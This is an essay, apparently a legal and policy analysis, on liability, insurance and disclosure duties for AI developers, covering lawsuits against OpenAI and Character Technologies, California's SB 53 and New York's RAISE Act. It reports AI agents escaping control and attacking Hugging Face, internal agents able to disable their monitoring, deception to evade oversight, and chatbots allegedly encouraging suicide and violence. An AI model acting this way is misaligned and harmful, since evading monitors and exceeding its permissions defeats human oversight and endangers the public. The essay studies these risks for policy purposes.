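In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for such exclusions. One of the broadest, from W.R. Berkley, applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Not every insurer with permission will use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

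In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that the worry about insurability is exaggerated, because many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them. They expect specialist policies to grow like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also notes that ordinary business policies already cover many AI risks. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its growth does not show that it made anyone safer.

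Specialist AI policies exist, but they are small. Armilla covers a customer for up to $25 million for losses such as those from a model's false statements. AIUC offers up to $50 million to customers that pass a safety certification with outside tests every three months. Munich Re sells policies that pay out if an AI tool makes more errors than the agreed limit. AIUC's certification resembles the inspections that Schwarcz and Wolff found missing in cyber insurance, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents losses.

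Frontier developers can buy some liability insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, partly from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

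Correlated losses help explain the low limits. An insurer that sold $25 million policies to 1,000 businesses using the same model could owe $25 billion because of one defect.

### Should the government cover the largest losses?

Governments have often stepped in when insurers would not cover catastrophes. The United States did so for terrorism after September 11, when insurers stopped selling cover or charged so much for it that major building projects halted. CSIS proposes a similar federal backstop for AI, under which the government would pay losses above a set amount. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but adopt it only once there is better data on losses.

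A July 2026 report with 37 authors, including people from AIUC, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches how the layers might work. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry pool the next tens of billions, with the government backstopping both. According to CSIS, the report warns that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged risk-taking.

An AI backstop could do the same. Suppose the private layers paid the first $30 billion of a $200 billion disaster that had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The government's promise to pay the rest would be worth $1.7 billion a year. If developers got it free, any precaution that halved the risk would save taxpayers $850 million a year, none of which would go to developers. Trout's proposal to charge for each large training run according to its risk would address this, but only if officials could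 estimate the risk.

Congress would also have to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the attack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

### A market or a ban?

The effect of a mandate would depend mostly on how much cover it required. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. The owner of a single nuclear reactor pays about 0.2 per cent for its $500 million of cover. Trout expects that no insurer would sell a developer cover much above $500 million.

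Insurers could therefore already meet a legal requirement for $300 million of cover, but the requirement would hardly change the incentives of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Its benefit would come from insurers' inspections, if they carried them out.

A law that did nothing but require $2 billion or more in coverage would effectively ban any developer that could not use its own capital instead. If the law accepted capital, Anthropic and its largest rivals could comply without consulting an outsider, but smaller companies could not comply at all. If it accepted only insurance, even the richest developers would have to stop until somebody created an insurer for them.

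Weil might accept that result, because he wants a model kept off the market if nobody will back it with enough money. But insurers refuse both risks they know to be high and risks they can't measure. Their refusal to cover the first nuclear plants did not show that the plants were too dangerous to build.

A large insurance mandate could create a market if Congress also arranged for the supply of coverage, as it did for nuclear power with a cap on liability and an industry pool. Congress would need to decide who would sell the coverage, how much each developer would contribute to the pool, and who would pay for losses exceeding the pool before developers had to comply.

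## Slow courts and the difficulty of proof

Liability insurers pay only when their customer owes somebody money, and it can take years to establish that a developer does. Critics who call courts too slow to govern AI may mean that victims wait too long for compensation, or that the threat of damages comes too late to change what developers do. The first is often true, since a stroke patient may need care years before a lawsuit ends. The second does not follow from the first, because a company can prepare today for damages it expects to owe in 2030.

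### When delay weakens the incentive

In the hospital example, the $300,000 containment system cuts the developer's expected damages by $800,000 a year. If the developer would pay those damages four years later and discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the saving is worth about $546,000 today, so it still buys the system. It would not buy the system if its discount rate were above about 28 per cent. A start-up short of cash might have a rate that high, as might an executive who expects to leave soon. Courts can offset some discounting by adding interest to the award.

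Uncertain verdicts need not weaken the incentive to take care, as long as awards are right on average. But the incentive weakens if managers ignore judgments that seem remote, or expect the company to fail before one arrives.

Delay matters more if the technology changes before any court has explained what developers must do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reported that the time horizon of AI models on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

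Courts have moved more slowly than that. One woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company was still asking a federal court to dismiss the case in September 2026. Lawsuits against social media companies are further along. The lead cases listed in *California cases to watch in 2026* have docket numbers from 2022, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) mentions a California verdict in March 2026. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow over such periods at METR's rate.

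| Case | Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suit to main ruling | 7 months | 4-fold |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suit to settlement | 15 months | 18-fold |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suit to December 2026, with no judgment | 15 months | 18-fold |
| Florida State University shooting | Shooting to OpenAI's request for dismissal | 17 months | 26-fold |
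| California social media cases | Start of litigation to verdict | More than 3 years | More than 1,000-fold |

METR's recent rate may overstate progress in earlier years, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, a ruling on which tests a 2025 chatbot needed may be of little use to developers testing an agent that can do a day's work alone.

Other rulings last longer. If a court decides that software is a product, or that developers owe a duty to strangers, the decision also applies to next year's models. Changing technology therefore causes the most trouble under negligence, where each case depends on the precautions available at the time. Under strict liability, a developer needs no precedent about precautions, but it does need to know that the rule applies to it, which is one reason Weil wants a statute.

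Companies have also changed their products before any judgment. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* reports that after being sued, Character Technologies and OpenAI introduced parental controls, and OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. Bad publicity may partly explain these changes.

Judges can act within days when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge soon ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Blocking one account places almost no burden on OpenAI, but a judge asked to stop the release of a frontier model would face a much harder decision.

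### Proving that the model caused the harm

In the chatbot cases, transcripts usually establish what the model wrote. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, killed himself in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The family must still persuade a jury that the conversations led to Mathias's death. OpenAI can point to anything else in a user's life that might have led to the death.

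A hacking victim may not even have a transcript and, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, may never know what part AI played. The time limit for suing could then run out before the victim learns they have a claim. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would give victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.

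### Proving carelessness, and by whom

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show what a reasonable developer would have done. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing. A plaintiff who proposes a specific test can expect the developer's experts to say it would not have worked.

A developer may also argue that its rivals have the same problem, which helps but is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them.

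The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to prove a design defect. If an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific one. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would do something similar within negligence law.

Most plaintiffs will also need expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan expects experts without ties to the leading labs to be scarce. Judges who appointed their own experts would face the same shortage, but families who sue together can share the cost of experts. In a memorandum filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for families suing OpenAI expected to need terabytes of electronic records and testimony from many experts.

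The plaintiff must also sue the right company. That has been easy so far, because users know which chatbot they were talking to. It would be harder for a hospital that was hacked by an AI agent and found only traces of the intrusion. The agent might combine models from two developers with a start-up's software, or run on an open model that someone had modified. Even OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Laws that require developers to keep and disclose records would help with all of these problems.

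### Paying in proportion to the probability

US courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A plaintiff recovers full damages by showing a 51 per cent chance that the defendant did, but nothing by showing a 49 per cent chance.

Suppose criminals break into 100 hospitals a year, doing $10 million of harm each time. A developer then carelessly releases an agent that hacks unprompted, and the total rises to 140. Nobody can tell which 40 break-ins the agent caused. The chance that it caused any particular one is 40/140, or 29 per cent, so every hospital would lose its case.

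| Break-ins a year | Caused by the agent | Chance the agent caused a given one | Developer pays under the usual rule | Developer pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | $0 | $400 million |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The usual rule charges the developer too little in one case and too much in the other, while proportional liability charges the right amount in both. If *b* break-ins would have happened anyway and the agent adds *a* more, the chance that the agent caused any given break-in is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A developer that pays that share of all *a* + *b* losses pays for exactly *a* of them, which is the number its agent caused.

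Courts already do this in a few areas. Many states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. If a doctor's carelessness cut that chance from 40 to 25 per cent, the award might be 15 per cent of full damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not tell which company had made the pills. Each company would pay according to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took.

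Market shares made sense there because the companies sold the same drug. AI agents differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a careful developer runs 80,000 agents that cause 8 break-ins a year, and a careless one runs 20,000 that cause 32. Dividing damages by market share would make the careful developer pay for 32 break-ins and the careless one for 8. A court could adjust the shares if it had reliable tests of how often each developer's agents break into systems.

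These methods work best when similar accidents happen often enough to count. If a terrorist who had consulted a chatbot released a pathogen that killed a million people, experts would have to estimate how likely he would have been to succeed without the chatbot, with few if any comparable attacks to guide them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that it resulted from his extensive and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, she also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

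In May 2025 the federal judge let the case proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and, at least at that stage, rejected the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Other courts can disagree with the ruling.

Garcia was about harm to a user, but its speech ruling could matter in a catastrophe. A developer whose model had explained how to make a biological weapon might also claim that the explanation was protected speech, and the weapon's victims could cite Garcia in reply.

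Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal and regulatory trouble among other things. It had also struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against a company, and anyone with an unsettled claim may now recover only part of it. These suits involved far less harm than a catastrophe would cause.

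### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, alleging negligence, failure to warn and a defective product. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family's strict products liability claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI defends its testing and guardrails, and also argues that products liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

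In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question.

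Even a complete victory for the Raines would leave liability for catastrophes largely unsettled. A ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product would not help someone hurt by a model its developer had never sold.

The Florida State University case is closer to a terrorist's use of a model, because it concerns violence against other people. OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If the court agrees, people hurt by a terrorist who had used a model would face the same defence. They would have a better chance of winning if the developer's monitoring had flagged the terrorist.

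### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, becoming the first state to sue the company. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking damages, changes in conduct and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

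Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe, especially for children. The states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and the danger of rogue agents. Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of the nine cases.

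Deception claims can avoid some problems of proof, because a state can seek penalties for misleading statements without tracing a death to a particular conversation. In Florida, the maximum penalty for 100,000 violations would be $1 billion. But the penalty depends on how often the company misled people, not on how dangerous its models are. A developer that made no promises about safety could run the same risks and owe nothing under these claims. Iowa's count on testing is more relevant to catastrophic risk, because it concerns what the company does with its agents.

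### California v. OpenAI

Of these cases, California's suit of 16 November 2026 is closest to the concerns about catastrophe. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

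Bonta argues that these practices are a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The court has not yet ruled.

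This approach fits catastrophic risk better than a suit for damages. California can cite dangers to critical infrastructure that have not yet hurt anyone, and a court order could require better containment before a worse escape occurs. The judge would then do much of a regulator's work, deciding which safeguards are adequate and checking that OpenAI uses them.

The case also gives some support to the fear that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could disable the systems monitoring them, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those disclosures make the state's case easier to prove, and a rival that looked for the same problems less carefully would have given California less evidence to use against it.

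## Disclosure duties that make liability enforceable

To sue an AI developer successfully, a plaintiff usually needs evidence that only the developer has, such as test results, activity logs and internal warnings. But the prospect of lawsuits gives the developer a reason not to run the test, keep the log or write the warning. Legislators can try to solve this by requiring developers to create and share these records.

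### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan thinks some of this incentive to avoid testing would exist without tort law, because bad test results can damage a company's reputation, but lawsuits strengthen it. A company that investigates its product can use the records to show a jury it was careful, but the same records may help prove that the product caused the injury and that executives knew about the danger. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but federal regulators press them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although society depends heavily on developers to discover new dangers.

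The choice between strict liability and negligence affects which records a developer would rather not have. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example sues for $10 million. A log of the agent's actions would raise the hospital's chance of proving that this agent broke in from 25 to 100 per cent. A memo warning of weak containment would raise its chance of proving carelessness, which it must prove only under negligence, from 50 to 90 per cent.

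| Record | Added expected damages under strict liability | Added expected damages under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The log alone | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |
| The memo, if the log already exists | $0 | $4 million |

The log hurts the developer's case more under strict liability because the hospital wins once it proves causation. The memo matters less, though a jury could still use it to justify punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering.

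Ramakrishnan applies this to open release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If criminals use an openly released model instead, their victims will struggle to show which model it was. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to choose open release, even though it is riskier. Under negligence, a jury might find that choice careless, a risk the developer doesn't face under strict liability.

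*Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough records can help developers in court. It cites nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, who heard from judges, lawyers and insurers that good governance records can greatly reduce a company's exposure to liability. But nuclear operators must keep extensive records anyway, whereas an AI developer with no such duty can weigh the risk of keeping good records against the risk of keeping none.

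### What lawsuits bring out

Some scholars think lawsuits are good at uncovering hidden information. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will look for evidence of it, and what they find may embarrass the company or prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls. On this view, a less obvious drawback of strict liability is that it gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate what the company did.

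Ramakrishnan accepts that this argument has some merit, but he would still let juries infer carelessness from a model's malfunction. He thinks it may be wrong to make injured people pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs have another reason to investigate, since evidence of serious wrongdoing tends to increase damages awards.

California's case against OpenAI suggests how much a developer can keep from the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general could subpoena OpenAI weeks before suing, which a private plaintiff generally can't do.

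Still, investigators can obtain only records that exist. Lawsuits may therefore expose what a developer already knows but discourage it from learning more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI.

### Published safety plans

Published safety plans can help a plaintiff prove carelessness, because a court can compare the defendant's precautions with those its rivals say they take.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such plans. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies the duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50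 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer must follow its framework and publish a report with each new model.

This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that writes "we take containment seriously" has made a promise it can hardly break, unlike one that writes "we test containment before every release." New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, may reduce the problem slightly. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it.

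### Incident reports

Victims could use incident reports to learn which company's model harmed them and to show that a developer had seen the same failure before. Both states require reports, but in a form that gives victims little direct help.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred |
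| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can the public obtain the report through a records request? | No | No |

The New York rules come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Officials in both states may pass reports to other government bodies, but neither state's reporting section requires anyone to tell the victim. The annual public summaries will be anonymous.

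California's definition of an incident is also narrow. The hospital break-in would probably count, because the developer lost control of a model and a patient was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face may not have counted, since it injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage. It could still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

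Both deadlines start only once the developer knows something. The reporting duty therefore shares the weakness it is supposed to correct, since a developer that monitors its agents poorly may never have to report.

Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless prefer California's focus on reporting to broader liability. They think reports will help insurers and governments learn which safeguards work. In their view, officials lost 20 years of similar data on cyberattacks because they left insurers to collect it.

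### Can victims use these laws?

Injured people cannot sue under either act. Only the attorney general can seek California's civil penalty, and New York expressly declines to create a private right to sue. But California's act preserves people's rights under other law, and so does New York's (New York State Senate, *Duties and obligations*, 2026). California's $1 million cap therefore limits only the state's penalty, not what victims can recover in tort.

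A victim could use a published framework as evidence of what the developer knew or thought necessary. Incident reports are harder to get because SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. But the law does not make them privileged in court, so a plaintiff who had already sued could ask the developer for its copy.

Violating SB 53 might also help to prove negligence. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law and thereby causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A late report would rarely have caused the break-in it described, but failing to run a containment test promised in the framework might have caused one. Even then, a court could decide that SB 53 exists to inform the public rather than to protect particular victims.

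Both states adopted smaller penalties than they first considered. A California Legislature analysis lists a late cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) preserves an earlier version of the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

### Whistleblowers, logs and auditors

Employees may know about a danger that no document mentions. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial catastrophic danger from the developer's activities, or a violation of the act. Unlike injured outsiders, these employees can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the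 company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a victim's lawyer or a journalist. Late amendments removed contractors from its coverage. The RAISE Act has no separate section on whistleblowers.

Logs can show whether a particular agent broke into a system and what it did there. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep records of their agents' activity. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk. That class depends mainly on a system's intended use, such as hiring or policing, so a general-purpose agent may fall outside it. A broad logging duty would reduce users' privacy,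 since chatbot records can contain very private conversations. It would also do little for open models running on computers the developer doesn't control.

Independent audits could show, before anyone is hurt, whether a developer's precautions work. They would also give the court an assessment that neither side had commissioned for the trial. Ramakrishnan notes that outside testers now rely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, so they have a strong reason not to upset the developers. A legal right of access would make testers more independent.

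Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in an earlier draft of California's SB 53, but the enacted law has no such section. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors and report how involved those assessors were, but they are not required to use any.

### Court orders and missing evidence

US plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. In federal court, they can usually do this only if the judge finds their claim plausible on the facts alleged. A hospital that doesn't know whose AI agent attacked it may struggle to allege enough facts.

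Discovery also works poorly when the evidence no longer exists. A company generally has to preserve records only once it expects a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to keep them from its opponent. A developer that routinely deletes agents' logs after 30 days might therefore face no penalty. Under a stronger presumption, a developer that failed to keep legally required logs would have to disprove causation.

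Even with complete logs, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Weil argues that this is a serious obstacle in negligence cases, because it may be impossible to show that another safety test would have revealed the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. No one could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages.

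That leniency depends on strong evidence of carelessness, which is another reason plans and audits matter. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, where plaintiffs don't have to produce such evidence, judges might dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm, in some cases before the victim sued. If the company disobeyed the order during a damages claim, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that a proven fault led to the system's harmful output. The company could have tried to rebut either presumption.

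The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. That left the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several rules make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
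- If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once the victim establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

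The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, except that a European developer could not avoid liability by showing it had been careful.

The directive would help the patient who had the stroke, but not the hospital. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory before its developer put it on the market or into service.

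Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make ignorance and secrecy expensive. A developer that lost a tort suit would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It could also owe more if it had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that type of risk. Officers and directors who had not hired such experts would be personally liable after certain catastrophes.

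Suppose a developer learns that its agent caused the $10 million hospital break-in. If it tells the hospital, it will have to pay the full amount. If it says nothing, the hospital has a one-in-four chance of finding out, so the developer expects to pay $2.5 million. A $1 million penalty for silence, even if it were sure to be imposed, would raise that only to $3.5 million.

Extra damages of $30 million would remove the advantage of staying silent, because a one-in-four chance of paying $40 million has an expected cost of $10 million. In general, if the harm is *D* and the chance of discovery is *q*, the extra damages must be at least *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With a one-in-20 chance of discovery, they would have to be at least $190 million, or 19 times the harm. The Supreme Court usually allows only single-digit ratios for punitive damages.

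Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, disclosure to the government would be enough, so a developer could avoid the extra damages by filing a confidential report that the hospital never saw. The threat of extra damages also works only if somebody eventually wins a lawsuit.

He also suggests a standard of care under which a developer could owe extra damages after a catastrophe for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable rival used, if the omission was plausibly a cause. Published safety plans would make such omissions easier to find. But developers might then avoid being the first to adopt, or at least to publish, an expensive precaution.

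Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the incentive not to look for risks. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to let independent experts check their work before harm occurs. He was less convinced in 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging.

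### The hospital's case with and without the duties

Suppose the hospital has only traces of the intrusion. The developer deleted the agent's logs after 30 days, never commissioned an audit and published a vague safety plan. The hospital must identify the developer, prove it was careless and show proper care would have prevented the break-in. The chances below are invented, and each applies only if the hospital has succeeded at the earlier steps.

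| | No disclosure duties | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | All the duties above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the developer | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Prove carelessness | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Prove that care would have prevented the break-in | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Win the case | 14% | 17% | 50% |
| Developer's expected damages per year without the containment system | $140,000 | $168,000 | $504,000 |

The two state laws help the hospital a little in showing carelessness, because it can compare published frameworks, but they don't help it identify the developer, since the incident report goes to officials.

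With all the duties in place, the developer must keep its logs and tell the hospital what its agent did. An auditor's report and an engineer's warning show that the containment was weak, and a presumption helps link that weakness to the break-in.

The developer's decision depends on the last row of the table. The containment system costs $300,000 a year and removes the developer's liability if courts accept it as reasonable care. The developer therefore installs it only if the hospital's chance of winning is above 30 per cent, which in this example requires the full set of duties. Installing it saves society $500,000 a year. If the duties helped to prevent no other harm, they would be worth having only if logs, audits and reports cost less than that.

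## Bills that would expand developers' liability

Better evidence would help victims win under existing law. Legislators can also change what victims have to prove, and at least six US proposals made by October 2026 would have done so. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer must be.

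| Proposal | Who could be liable | Harm covered | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes | Strict liability | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever state products liability law covers | Defect | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of almost any AI, and some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional | Negligence, broken warranty or dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
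| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm that agents do to third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Lack of reasonable safeguards, or reckless deployment | Senators announced it around 1 October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Foreseeable harm | Duty of care | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 |

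A model bill is a template that an outside group offers to legislatures, and a discussion draft is a text that a member of Congress publishes for comment. Federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they were. Any of the following would count:

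- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The deaths, injuries and damage can be added up over 12 months, so a series of ordinary accidents could qualify. In the earlier diagnosis example, a chatbot led doctors to miss 10 fatal illnesses a year in one group of hospitals but helped save 50 other patients. If ten such groups used it, the 100 deaths would meet the threshold, and the developer would be strictly liable for them even though its chatbot had also helped save 500 people. A law written for disasters could discourage the useful everyday answers that Ramakrishnan wants to protect.

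The Act has no effect below its thresholds. It probably wouldn't help the hospital in the running example, because only one patient had a stroke and the damage was only $10 million. The hospital's best argument would be that the break-in significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Under the Act, a company could owe damages only if it trained a model with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and controls a model capable of catastrophe. The Act exempts businesses that deploy the model, its users, cloud providers and universities, though they could still be liable under other laws. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. The Act would void any contract that made someone else cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

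If several frontier developers contributed to the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect all of their damages from any one of them. That company could then ask the others for their share. The group includes the developer of any model whose answers were used to train the harmful one, a process called "distillation". The text makes no exception for distillation without permission. A US company might therefore owe damages because a foreign rival had copied its closed model, unless a court found the connection too remote.

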